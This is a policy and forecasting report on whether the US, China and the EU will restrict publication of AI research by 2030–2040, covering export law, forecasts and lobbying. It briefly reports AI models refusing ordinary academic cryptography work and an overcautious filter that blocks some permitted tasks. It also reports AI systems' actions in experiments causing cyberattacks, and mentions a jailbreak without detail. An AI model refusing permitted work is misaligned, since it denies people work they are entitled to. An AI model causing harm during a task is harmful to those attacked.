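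Most AI research doesn't meet the first step because it isn't on the control list. In 2013 Fouchier told CIDRAP that the ruling didn't affect his plans to study another flu virus, H7N9, because that wasn't on the list either. A government can still require a licence for unlisted knowledge if it tells the exporter that the recipient may use it for weapons of mass destruction, or for military purposes in a country under an arms embargo. That power is much better suited to a shipment to a suspect buyer than to a paper published for anyone to read.

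Dutch officials could act because Fouchier had described his results in public and then waited months for a journal to publish them. An AI researcher can post a paper the day it is finished, before any authority has heard of it. Fouchier warned that hundreds of papers a year on listed pathogens would need permits if other countries followed the Dutch. A broad AI entry on the export control list would probably cover far more papers.

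### The AI Act, the Charter and research security

The AI Act of 2024, the EU's main law on AI, regulates systems and models as products, so it does not cover a paper describing a method. The Act also exempts models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and all research and testing before a product reaches the market, except tests in real-world conditions.

Open release gets a more limited exemption. Putting a general-purpose model's weights online for download generally counts as placing the model on the market, even if the laboratory charges nothing. If the licence is free and open, the developer can skip much of the technical documentation but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. This exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", whose developers must assess and reduce the risks whether or not they share the weights.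 The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the threshold in the abandoned US weights rule and the Chinese draft.

These duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It could use this power against open weights, but not against the paper that explains how the developer trained them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but those rules don't concern publication either.

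A stricter EU law would have to comply with the Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 13 provides that scientific research "shall be free of constraint", and Article 11 protects the freedom to impart information across borders. In a 2020 case about Hungary's treatment of the Central European University, the EU's Court of Justice held that academic freedom includes the freedom to distribute knowledge. The EU may restrict these rights by law if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and leaves the essence of the right intact.

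European judges therefore have more room than American ones to accept a permit system. The European Court of Human Rights examines prior restraints with great care but doesn't presume them unlawful. Judges might well uphold a licence requirement for a few kinds of finding, such as working attacks on encryption, but a permit requirement for AI papers in general would be hard to defend as proportionate. The Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law, so it would apply to a licence like Fouchier's but not to a purely national secrecy order.

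EU governments have so far preferred to give universities advice. In May 2024 their Council adopted a recommendation on research security, which says research should be as open as possible and as closed as necessary. It asks universities to assess the risks of international projects, check their foreign partners, train staff and put someone in charge of research security. The European Commission (2021) had earlier recommended internal compliance programmes for research involving dual-use items. Neither document is binding, and both mainly concern partners and procedures rather than publication, though a nervous university might hold back a paper because of them.

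The changes now under discussion could both protect and restrict research freedom. In May 2025 Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised to write the freedom of scientific research into EU law. Two months later the Commission proposed letting Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, support projects with both military and civilian uses from 2028. SIPRI warns that this would make the basic-research exemption harder to apply, because even early work might be intended for military use. More AI laboratories could then face limits on what they release, from their grants or from export law.

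The Commission is also evaluating the Dual-Use Regulation itself. Its *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* gave the public from 23 July to 15 October 2026 to comment. The evaluation covers effects on international research collaboration, according to the Finnish Foreign Ministry's *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation*, so universities can use it to ask for a clear rule on manuscripts. No EU institution is known to have proposed a licence requirement or a ban for AI papers.

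### How long a new EU law would take

The Commission proposes most EU laws, and the Parliament and the Council must then agree on a text. The Dual-Use Regulation took almost five years. The Commission proposed it in September 2016, and negotiators reached an informal deal only in November 2020, according to European Sources Online. The table's intervals are calculated from the official dates.

| Law | Proposed | Applies from | Years |
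|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Markets Act | December 2020 | May 2023 | 2.4 |
| Digital Services Act | December 2020 | February 2024 | 3.2 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 4.3 |
| Dual-Use Regulation | September 2016 | September 2021 | 5.0 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | September 2022 | December 2027 | 5.2 |

The median time from proposal to application is 4.3 years. At that pace, a law proposed in January 2027 would apply in spring 2031, too late for the 2030 date. Even at the faster pace of the Digital Markets Act, the Commission would have to propose the law by about August 2028 to meet that date. The later dates are much easier to meet, because at the median pace a law proposed as late as September 2031 could apply by the end of 2035, and one proposed in September 2036 could apply by the end of 2040.

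Five laws are a small sample, and all of them were broad and contested. A short law after a serious incident might pass much faster, but a revision of the Dual-Use Regulation probably wouldn't. The Commission has until September 2028 to finish its evaluation. If it proposed a new text in early 2029 and the negotiations took as long as last time, the text would apply in early 2034.

The ban question is about when the EU *adopts* a policy, which comes earlier. The Digital Markets Act took 21 months from proposal to adoption, and the AI Act took a little over three years. To adopt a policy by the end of 2028, the EU would need a proposal very soon and unusually quick negotiations.

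The EU could act faster through existing powers than through new legislation, either by using the six-month route for adding items to Annex I or by imposing sanctions. In March 2022, within a week of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council banned the broadcasts of RT and Sputnik, two Russian state outlets, and the EU's General Court upheld the ban on RT France that July. The EU can therefore stop publication within days if all its governments agree. But it was acting against a hostile state's media in wartime, and restricting European researchers would be much harder.

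### The EU's status in 2025 and now

On the broad reading, the EU narrowly met the test at the end of 2025. Horizon Europe funds a lot of AI research, and the Commission can make grants conditional on limiting the circulation of security-sensitive results. The Dual-Use Regulation also required export licences for some unpublished knowledge about AI hardware. The EU did not meet the test if we count only new measures since December 2023 aimed at AI findings, because the AI Act does not regulate papers and the 2024 recommendation is general advice.

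As of December 2026, the overall answer is still a narrow yes. The US and China have both drafted measures this year that would control some AI findings, while the EU has only added more hardware to its dual-use export control list.

Strictly speaking, the EU did not regulate the publication of AI research in 2025 and still does not, though there is a respectable argument that it does. If the Dutch government's view of the law is correct, an author who sends a foreign journal an unpublished and practical method for breaking codes already needs a licence, whether a person or an AI model found the method. But no authority is known to have demanded a licence for an AI paper, and the only judgment that supported the Dutch view no longer stands.

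A single national licensing office could change that without any new law, by making the same demand of a cryptographer that the Dutch made of Fouchier. The demand should count as a yes for the EU because the office would be applying an EU rule, but a resolver who looked only for action in Brussels might miss it.

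## From evidence to probabilities for 2030, 2035 and 2040

All three governments arguably meet the broad reading already, so most of the uncertainty about 2030 and later is about the strict reading. There appear to be no published forecasts of either the attempt question or the ban question, including on Metaculus, Good Judgment (a forecasting company that grew out of Tetlock's research), the play-money market Manifold, or the real-money markets Polymarket and Kalshi. However, forecasters have made numerical forecasts about related policies, and events in 2026 have tested some of them.

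### Forecasts of neighbouring policies

Export controls on AI models are the nearest subject with several forecasts. Metaculus' *Will the US restrict transfer of trained AI models before 2026?* covered how widely the US would deny trained models to foreigners. In January 2025, 13 forecasters gave an 89% chance that it would deny them to some organisations, 85% that it would deny them to up to 99 countries, and 10% that it would deny them to 100 or more. That month the Biden administration introduced its control on closed weights, which the Commerce Department never enforced. By late October, 17 forecasters put these chances at 90%, 80% and 1%.

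Forecasters on a similar Metaculus question, *Will the US enact export controls for some generative AI software* (dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred, 2023), gave a very different answer. In late October 2025, the 119 of them put the chance at 18%. The two groups probably disagreed about whether the unenforced rule already counted, since with nine weeks of the year left they could hardly have differed that much about what the government would do next. Neither event would be a publication restriction, because US export rules exempt most of what developers publish.

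Forecasters thought it much less likely that the government would cut off access to hosted models. In October 2025, 93 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US restrict access outside the US to some APIs* (2023) gave a 1.9% chance of a restriction on foreign access by the end of the year. APIs are the interfaces through which outside programs use such models. In Metaculus' *Will the US restrict use of generative AI via API before 2026?*, 19 forecasters gave a 7% chance of a rule barring everyone outside the US who lacked a licence.

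According to Lawfare, officials cited a possible "jailbreak", a trick that gets round a model's safeguards, when the US barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. The order came after the forecasters' deadline, so it didn't prove them wrong, but it would have surprised them. If the risk was constant, a 1.9% chance over nine weeks equals about 11% a year, or 7% from late October to the day of the order. Traders in Manifold's *Will the US implement software export controls for frontier AI models* would have been less surprised. In November 2025, 23 of them gave a 77% chance of export controls on the most advanced models by 2028, and according to the market's description, such a policy might also restrict access.

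The RAND Forecasting Initiative, run by a US research institute, asked whether the US would introduce new export controls on AI chips, cloud computing or model weights between May and December 2025. Its crowd put the chance at about 56% at the end of July and 10% in early December. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* records a final forecast of 5% and an outcome of no. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows that in early December the crowd also put the chance of a federal law regulating AI by the end of the year at 1%. That forecast covered only 26 days, so it is little guide to what Congress might do by 2030.

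RAND's next question on the subject shows how much resolution criteria matter. *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2025) ran until 31 July 2026 and covered controls aimed at the most advanced models, but excluded any measure limited to a single company or country. A forecaster who predicted the June order against Anthropic exactly would still have had good reason to answer no.

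Some forecasts about government power over AI companies look better after 2026. *Will the US government mandate security clearance* (2025) is a Metaculus question about whether the people who lead work on the top models at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic will need clearances before 2028. In August 2025, 60 forecasters put the chance at 40%, with a range of 24% to 55%, and 82 forecasters gave the same figure that November. The NSA's draft rules on cryptography would therefore not have shocked them. Even so, the drafts might not make the answer yes, because they cover people doing sensitive cryptography, who may not lead work on any top model. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story, also reports that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

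Forecasters were less prepared for a government veto over new models. In June 2025, 18 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) gave a 10% chance that the government would have such power before 2028. Sixteen months later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described a "de facto" licensing system for AI models that the administration ran under an unpublished framework. An unpublished framework may not count as "formal" power, but few of the 18 can have expected such a system so soon. In February 2026, Manifold traders gave a 49% chance that the US would, by 2028, require a licence to develop the most advanced models.

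Forecasts about limits on computing power and government control of a company are less directly related to regulating publication. Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026?* resolved as no, and in June 2026, 106 forecasters on the site gave a 39.9% chance of US limits on computing capacity before 2050. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) covers the period before 2029. Forecasters put the chance at 20% in November 2025 (82 forecasters) and 23% in June 2026 (111 forecasters). The June order and the NSA's request to pause neither limit computing power nor give the government control of a company. A government that took over a company could keep its research secret, but that research would then belong to the government, which the strict reading excludes.

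The most careful forecast in this area came from a three-hour workshop in 2025 with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. Anderson-Samways and Delaney report in *The US Government’s Role in Advanced AI Development* that the participants gave a 34% chance that a US government-led project would build and acquire the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. The estimate assumes that such a system appears first in the US, and by 2035. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. Across all participants, the 90% intervals averaged 11% to 61%, and the discussion barely changed their views.

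That question is also much narrower than it sounds, because the government counts as leading the project only if it decides when training starts and stops and acquires the finished model. Even strict regulation doesn't count, so nothing that happened in 2026 would. The participants expected the government to prefer less coercive methods, and gave only a 3% chance to a scenario in which it legally compels a company to build the system. They might have been surprised by how quickly it resorted to an order in June.

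The one long-range forecast about banning research comes from Manifold's market *Will the United States ban AI research by the end of 2037?*, where 97 traders in April 2025 gave a 20% chance that developing certain forms of AI would become illegal throughout the US. The market is about building AI, so a law against very large models would count even if researchers could still publish how to make them.

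Several prediction markets opened after the June order, but they are so thinly traded that they deserve very little weight. In Manifold's *Will more US AI models be subject to US export control directives*, 23 traders gave a 52% chance that the government would restrict another American model by the end of 2026. Manifold's *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model* stood at 40% with only five traders, and it excludes voluntary company actions such as the cryptography pause. Orrery's *US government bans an open source AI model in 2026?* tracks a Polymarket question that stood at 17% on 15 July, after less than $262 of trading.

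### What AI researchers think of prepublication review

Public and researcher opinion both affect how much resistance a restriction would meet, but the evidence is old. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences. The survey ran in September and October 2019, and 524 researchers completed at least part of it. Of these, 59% supported "pre-publication review" for "work that has some chance of adverse impact". Research institutions, not a government, would conduct the reviews.

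Among the same researchers, 84% thought authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% thought they must always share the trained model. They would presumably object more to a ban on describing methods than to a ban on releasing weights.

Researchers who support review by colleagues may not support review by the NSA. On a trust scale from 0 to 3, researchers working in the US gave the US military 0.73, while a 2018 sample of 2,000 American adults gave it 1.56. The public might accept a security agency's control over dangerous findings more readily than researchers would, but this is a guess based on trust ratings. No known survey covers the public's views on limits to publishing AI research. There is also no known newer survey of researchers on the subject, and opinions may have changed a good deal since 2019.

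### From precedents to a yearly rate

The hazard rate is the chance per year that a restriction arrives, given that none has arrived yet. If this rate, λ, stays constant, the probability that a restriction arrives by the end of year T is:

P(by year T) = 1 − exp(−λt)

Here t is the number of years from the end of 2026 to the end of year T. An assumed rate of 5% a year gives a probability of 18% by 2030, 36% by 2035 and 50% by 2040. The 2040 figure is lower than 70% (14 × 5%) because each year's risk applies only if no restriction came earlier.

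The formula counts a restriction as soon as it arrives, even if it doesn't last. The June 2026 order lasted 18 days. Soon after it began, Kalshi traders gave a 57% chance that Anthropic would restore access before 1 July. If a binding rule on AI papers were equally brief, the strict answer would still be yes for every later date.

We can estimate λ for the strict reading from the precedents in other fields by dividing the number of binding restrictions by the total number of years in which one could have been imposed.

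| Field | Start of the alarm | Binding US restriction on publication | Years counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear physics | 1939 | Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | 7.5 |
| Cryptography | 1976 | Secrecy order on Davida, 1978 | 1.5 |
| Recombinant DNA | 1974 | None | 10 |
| Nanotechnology | About 2000 | None | 10 |
| Bird flu | 2011 | None | 10 |

Each field without a binding restriction counts as ten years, on the assumption that officials stay alarmed for about a decade. That gives two restrictions in 39 years, or 5.1% a year.

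Two events are too few to estimate the rate of restrictions precisely. If restrictions arrive at random at a constant rate λ, the 90% confidence interval for λ runs from about 0.9% to 16% a year. The probability of at least one restriction by 2035 could then be anywhere from 8% to 77%.

The estimate also depends on which cases and years are included. Counting the three quiet fields up to 2026, instead of stopping after ten years, cuts the rate to 2% a year. Leaving out recombinant DNA and nanotechnology, where no one restricted publication, doubles the original rate to about 10%. So does counting the Dutch export licence for the bird flu paper, which was binding but not American. Anderson-Samways and Delaney faced the same problem when they gave their participants a set of 35 past US innovations. The government had led 23% of the past AI developments in the set, 57% of the dual-use technologies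 and 78% of the megaprojects, and advanced AI could belong in any of these groups.

Published forecasts provide a rough check. Rearranging the formula gives the constant rate that each forecast implies: λ = −ln(1 − P) / t, where t is now the time from the forecast's date to its deadline. The last column lists these calculated rates.

| Event in the US | Forecast | Deadline | Implied rate per year |
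|---|---|---|---|
| Clearances for heads of AI development | 40%, November 2025 | End of 2027 | 24% |
| Government control of an AI company | 23%, June 2026 | End of 2028 | 10% |
| Formal veto over new models | 10%, June 2025 | End of 2027 | 4% |
| Limits on computing capacity | 39.9%, June 2026 | End of 2049 | 2% |
| Ban on developing some forms of AI | 20%, April 2025 | End of 2037 | 2% |

A rate of 5% is well within this spread. The two questions with distant deadlines imply the lowest rates. Forecasters may expect most of the risk to come in the next few years, or they may be reluctant to give probabilities far above 40% for anything drastic. The policies also differ, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

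### Alarms and responses

In a trigger model, the hazard rate is λ = a × q, where a is the number of alarming AI results per year and q is the chance that a government responds to one of them by restricting publication. These two parts are easier to argue about than the hazard rate itself.

AI caused much alarm in 2026, but little of it concerned publishing. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) describe badly designed experiments that led to cyberattacks on the company Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the US. They also cite a report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The AI systems' actions caused the harm in these cases, and keeping a paper secret would not have prevented it. MacCarthy and Beier therefore want policymakers to oversee how companies run experiments, an approach similar to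 the US response to recombinant DNA in the 1970s.

An alarm counts towards a only if the finding itself would help someone do harm. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in encryption clearly qualify. The jailbreak behind the June order may qualify too, since anyone who read a full description could try it. The government responded to the jailbreak by cutting off access to the models. It responded to the encryption findings with the NSA's reported draft rules, including the first look at results. So one of the two alarms led to a proposal about publication, and neither has led to a binding rule.

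In the table of fields, two of the five alarms led to a binding restriction, which would make q 40%. That is probably too high for AI. The Atomic Energy Act came after a war in which the government had built the bomb itself, and the secrecy order on Davida lasted only months. Officials dealing with AI can also restrict access, weights or computing power instead of publication, which they could not do in those cases. If q is 15% and a serious alarm of the right kind comes every three years, the hazard rate is again 5% a year. If such alarms came every year, the rate would be 15%, and the probability by 2035 would rise from 36% to 74%.

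A scenario from 2023 shows how an alarm about AI can lead to restrictions on training rather than publication. It was one of several from a workshop of around 20 people that Metaculus ran with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In the scenario, terrorists use AI in 2026 to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the US leads the world towards a treaty that restricts very large training runs but not papers. The organisers warned that the workshop's forecasts, which had five or six contributors each on average, were of only "low to moderate resilience".

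The Chinese government could have stopped DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, three strong Chinese models, from being released with open weights, but did not. An article in Tech Policy Press infers that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in any of them. Openness also has a security benefit for Beijing. As Cheung and Wang point out, government and military users who hold a model's weights can run it offline on classified data, and no foreign provider can cut them off. This suggests a low q for ordinary model releases in China. It is weaker evidence about research on malicious code, whose export the October draft would prohibit.

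People tend to remember an alarm if a government acted on it and forget it otherwise, which makes q in the trigger model look higher than it is. More data won't easily fix this. The model's two parts also affect each other. Officials who have drafted rules after one alarm can act faster after the next, but a public that hears of an incident every week may stop being alarmed.

### Why the rate will change

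If no binding rule has been adopted yet, the chance of one in a given year is probably higher now than it will be in the 2030s. The NSA has draft rules, China's ministries are due to finish their catalogue, and AI systems are producing results that security agencies care about. If no binding rule follows by about 2029, that will be evidence that governments prefer other measures. Officials may also have less to restrict if companies keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons.

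Regulation may become more likely because more capable AI should make dangerous findings more frequent. A single disaster traced to a published paper could also quickly build political support for it. In the US, the president who takes office in January 2029 could withdraw or extend the current administration's measures.

If the rate changes over time, the sum of each year's λ replaces λt. For example, the rate might be 10% a year in 2027 and 2028, 5% from 2029 to 2035, and 3% from 2036 on. The totals are then 0.30 by 2030, 0.55 by 2035 and 0.70 by 2040, which give probabilities of 26%, 42% and 50%. A constant 5% also gives 50% by 2040 but only 18% by 2030, so two forecasters who agree about 2040 can still disagree considerably about 2030.

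Because λ is uncertain, long-range probabilities should be somewhat lower than a single best guess for it suggests. If the true rate is equally likely to be 1% or 9% a year, the probability by 2040 is the average of 13% and 72%, or about 42%. A constant rate of 5%, the average of the two rates, gives 50%. The gap is much smaller for 2030, when the probabilities are 17% and 18%.

### Why the three governments' decisions are linked

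A method for breaking common encryption would alarm the US, Chinese and EU governments at the same time. Governments also react to one another. In July 2026, while Chinese officials were discussing limits on the release of advanced models, US officials accused the Chinese company Moonshot of copying American systems. Lawfare quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that sanctions "will be on the table". The Chinese draft in October used the same computing threshold as the abandoned American rule on model weights.

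Rivalry can also push governments in opposite directions. Gordon (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that the June order created an opening for cheaper Chinese models. If the US also restricted papers, China could attract researchers and users by staying open. The two governments are also unlikely to agree on joint limits soon. In June 2026, 144 Metaculus forecasters gave a 9% chance that the US and China would agree to limit advanced AI development before 2029.

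The link between the three governments' decisions is probably positive on balance, and it matters most for the chance that at least one of them acts. If each has a hazard rate of 5% a year and they decide independently, the rates add up to 15%, and the chance of at least one restriction by 2035 is 74%. If half of each government's risk instead comes from shared shocks that make all three act at once, the combined rate is 10% (2.5% for the shocks plus 2.5% for each government), and the chance falls to 59%. If they always acted together, it would be 36%, the same as for one government alone.

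### Ranges by government, reading and date

The final estimates start from the 5% rate and adjust it for each government.

In the short term, the NSA's drafts and the companies' willingness to cooperate raise the strict estimate for the US. The First Amendment lowers it, as does the chance that the "first look" will be voluntary or give the agency no power to hold a paper back. If courts decide that model weights aren't speech, officials may regulate weights and leave papers alone. A rate of 4% to 15% a year until the end of 2030, and roughly 2% to 6% a year after that, seems reasonable.

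A hazard rate suits China less well, because its main decision will probably come at a predictable time, in 2027. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the ministries issue a final catalogue by 2030, and a 40% chance that it then forbids the first public release of some research code or lets officials refuse it. Together these give a 36% chance. Other routes, such as a new secrecy rule, might add 3% a year if the catalogue does neither, which brings the total to about 43%. The 40% is the least certain number, because the draft can be read either way.

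The EU has no such proposal pending, and a new law would take years. Regulation would most likely come from a national licensing office requiring an export licence for an AI paper, as the Dutch government did for Fouchier's. A constant probability of 1% to 4% a year covers this route and includes some allowance for new legislation.

The probabilities for a ban should be lower, because a licensing rule under which officials approve nearly every paper would meet the strict reading but would not be "designed to ban" anything. Reasonable ranges for a ban by 2035 are 10–30% for the US, 15–45% for China and 3–12% for the EU.

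The ranges in the table are judgements made for this report as of December 2026, not published forecasts or measured results. Each range covers the probabilities a well-informed person could reasonably hold. The broad rows count older rules that governments still apply to AI research. If only new measures aimed at AI findings counted, the EU's broad range for 2030 would fall to about 30–60%.

| Government | Reading | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 | Assumption that moves the estimate most |
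|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Broad | Over 95% | Over 95% | Over 95% | Contract terms and the NSA's reported drafts count as attempts |
| US | Strict | 15–45% | 25–60% | 30–70% | Whether the NSA gets a binding power to hold back findings |
| China | Broad | Over 95% | Over 95% | Over 95% | Secrecy review and export registration count as control of publication |
| China | Strict | 25–65% | 35–80% | 45–85% | Whether the final catalogue treats the first release of code or a paper as an export |
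| EU | Broad | 80–95% | 88–97% | 90–98% | Whether older export and grant rules count |
| EU | Strict | 4–15% | 10–30% | 15–45% | Whether a national office demands an export licence for an AI paper |
| At least one of the three | Strict | 30–75% | 45–85% | 55–90% | China's final catalogue, and how closely the governments' decisions are linked |

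## Who wants AI publication restricted, who opposes it, and what they spend

As of December 2026, the NSA wants control over some findings made with AI, and the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft accept a large government role in code-breaking. Cryptographers and independent security experts lead the opposition. AI companies and their investors spend far more than $15 million on American politics, though little of it appears to concern publication.

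### The case for restriction

Supporters of restriction argue that publishing a dangerous method lets more people misuse it, and that publishing an advance hands it to rival states.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, worked out when a publication helps attackers more than defenders. Its value to attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Attackers gain most if they are in a "Goldilocks zone", with enough skill to apply the finding but not enough to discover it. Its value to defenders also depends on whether a fix exists, how many people would work on one, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

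Each kind of release helps different people. A new scientific insight mainly helps highly capable groups that couldn't quite discover it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, and model weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

Publishing software flaws often improves security. Programmers can usually patch a flaw completely within weeks and deliver the patch through automatic updates, and attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. Door locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system.

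Shevlane and Dafoe think many misuses of AI are closer to the lock problem, because they exploit ordinary social habits. For example, criminals have used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive over the phone, and no one can patch people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Software that detects synthetic speech is only a partial answer, because attackers can train their systems to evade it, and screening calls would involve surveillance and false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in "a significant fraction of cases".

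That conclusion covers only security, not the benefits of open publication to science and the economy, so it doesn't show that governments should restrict even the papers that help attackers most. Shevlane and Dafoe also wrote when the main worry was fake text and speech.

The encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026 are harder to fix than software flaws but easier to fix than door locks. Organisations can switch to the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to resist quantum computers), which the weaknesses don't affect, but they need years to replace encryption everywhere they use it. If the companies published the attacks now, attackers could use them before most organisations had switched. The danger to new messages will shrink as organisations switch, so there is a better case for delaying publication than for banning it permanently.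 But messages that spies have already recorded will stay exposed.

The argument for keeping research from rival states depends on how far behind they are. A source in the Reuters report carried by Geo News cited estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by only 90 days. If that is right, secrecy might delay Chinese researchers by a few months, unless they steal the work first.

Sam Altman supported government control in the case of encryption, which he called "a little bit of special case" because the government has such a strong interest in it, but he didn't endorse official control over AI papers in general. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a broader proposal on 8 December, according to *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026). He suggested reserving certain dangerous AI capabilities, including the ability to break encryption, for government institutions and national laboratories.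 His proposal concerns access to models, but it would also limit what researchers without access could discover and publish.

### The case against

Opponents reply that secrecy also keeps information from defenders. Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits would leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed to attack. Castro works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that technology companies help fund.

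He cites two cases in which the government's own cryptography was the problem. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device whose keys government agencies would hold. Blaze, who later worked on master keys, found a serious weakness in it, and the administration eventually gave up the plan. The NSA also secretly influenced Dual_EC_DRBG, an official standard for generating cryptographic keys. The US standards agency withdrew it after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks exposed the NSA's efforts to undermine encryption.

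These cases are a good reason to be cautious about giving the NSA the first look at new findings. The agency both breaks and protects codes, so it could exploit a weakness before anyone repaired it. But in December 2026 it publicly urged organisations responsible for national security systems to stop relying on the weakened encryption, which is evidence against this concern.

Shevlane and Dafoe had already answered a version of Christopher Soghoian's objection that foreign companies could do the same research. They argue that a foreign state may be able to make the discovery, but many other potential attackers can't, and a policy should account for all of them. They also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same result, because every laboratory could make that excuse. They say researchers should instead choose the rule they would want the whole field to follow.

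That answer works better for a profession than for a government, whose rules don't bind laboratories abroad. Soghoian's point is also stronger for these findings, because Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third laboratory could too.

A source told Reuters that the pause in research had set Anthropic back nearly two months, which is most of a 90-day lead. This is a stronger argument against stopping research than against keeping the results secret, because a company that continued its research without publishing could keep its lead and help the government prepare.

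A clearance requirement would be particularly hard on foreign staff. Supporters could reply that defence contractors already work under such rules, but US AI companies have built their research teams by hiring worldwide. They would have to seek exemptions for foreign staff or limit key research to Americans, and a researcher who loses access to a project can take the same skills to a foreign competitor.

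Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, argues for academic freedom. He accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate, but fears the restrictions could let the NSA achieve "the strangulation of independent, and especially academic, research in cryptography". He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions that start-ups and independent researchers can't get. He predicts that some academics would move to Europe, others would join AI companies and work in secret, and talented foreign students would study elsewhere.

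Most of this is prediction, but Grubbs also reports that colleagues have told him leading models now refuse to help with ordinary academic work that they would have assisted with weeks earlier. While he was writing, Anthropic banned customers from using Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. The company acknowledged that its safeguards "may block some non-violative work", including the design of new cryptography and some number theory, but it expects them to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models. Very few users are cryptographers, so even that small share could include much of their work.

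Grubbs regards the models as scientific instruments, and a researcher without them may soon have much less to publish. Supporters of the limits could still say that academic freedom is intact, because Grubbs's colleagues can publish whatever they discover without using the models.

Companies have taken mixed positions on government control. Geller found that large companies were among the critics of the NSA's proposals, while Altman and Smith endorsed a strong government role. A company with good government contacts might accept controls that would shut out a smaller competitor. Support from the largest companies is therefore weak evidence that the controls are well designed.

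### What laboratories already withhold

AI laboratories began withholding research for safety reasons well before the NSA became involved. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text. The company released it in stages, withholding the weights of the larger versions at first because it feared that people would mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that partial secrecy was futile. Their success supports the objection about independent discovery, at least for a model that students could afford to train.

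Commercial secrecy has since become more important. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition as well as safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. Anthropic and OpenAI extended this established practice in December 2026, when they withheld their code-breaking methods.

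This secrecy makes a broad ban on publishing AI research less likely. If companies already keep their most valuable methods to themselves, a ban would mainly affect universities and companies that choose openness. Officials would face a fight over free speech for little gain. They may also get what they want by asking, as the NSA apparently did with the pause.

But the same secrecy makes prepublication review easier for companies to accept. They already check papers before release, so a government check would add a step to an existing process. A common rule would also stop rivals from winning prestige and recruits by publishing what a more cautious company withholds. Governments also have a reason to want review, because a company that hides a finding from the public may hide it from officials too. The NSA wants a first look, which would address that problem even if the company never planned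 to publish.

Laboratories' secrecy probably raises the chance of requests and agreed reviews more than the chance of a binding ban. Universities would have less reason to accept these requests and reviews, because academics build their careers on publishing.

### Lobbying budgets

Clients paid Washington lobbyists almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calculated in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

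The older technology companies still spend more. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million in spending by 11 technology companies and their trade associations in the first three months of 2026. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any Big Tech company.

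The table gives figures for individual companies. The 2025 totals come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and those for the first half of 2026 come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a *Financial Times* article. The EU budgets are what companies declared in the EU's lobbying register, collected in LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026).

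| Company | US federal, 2025 | US federal, first half of 2026 | EU, declared annual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | — | Over €10 million |
| Amazon | $17.9 million | — | €9 million |
| Google (Alphabet) | $13.1 million | About $6.5 million | — |
| Microsoft | $9.4 million | About $5 million | €7 million |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | — | — |
| Anthropic | — | $3.5 million | — |
| OpenAI | — | $2.2 million | — |

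A dash doesn't mean that a company spent nothing. The figures cover lobbying on every subject, including tax, antitrust and data centres.

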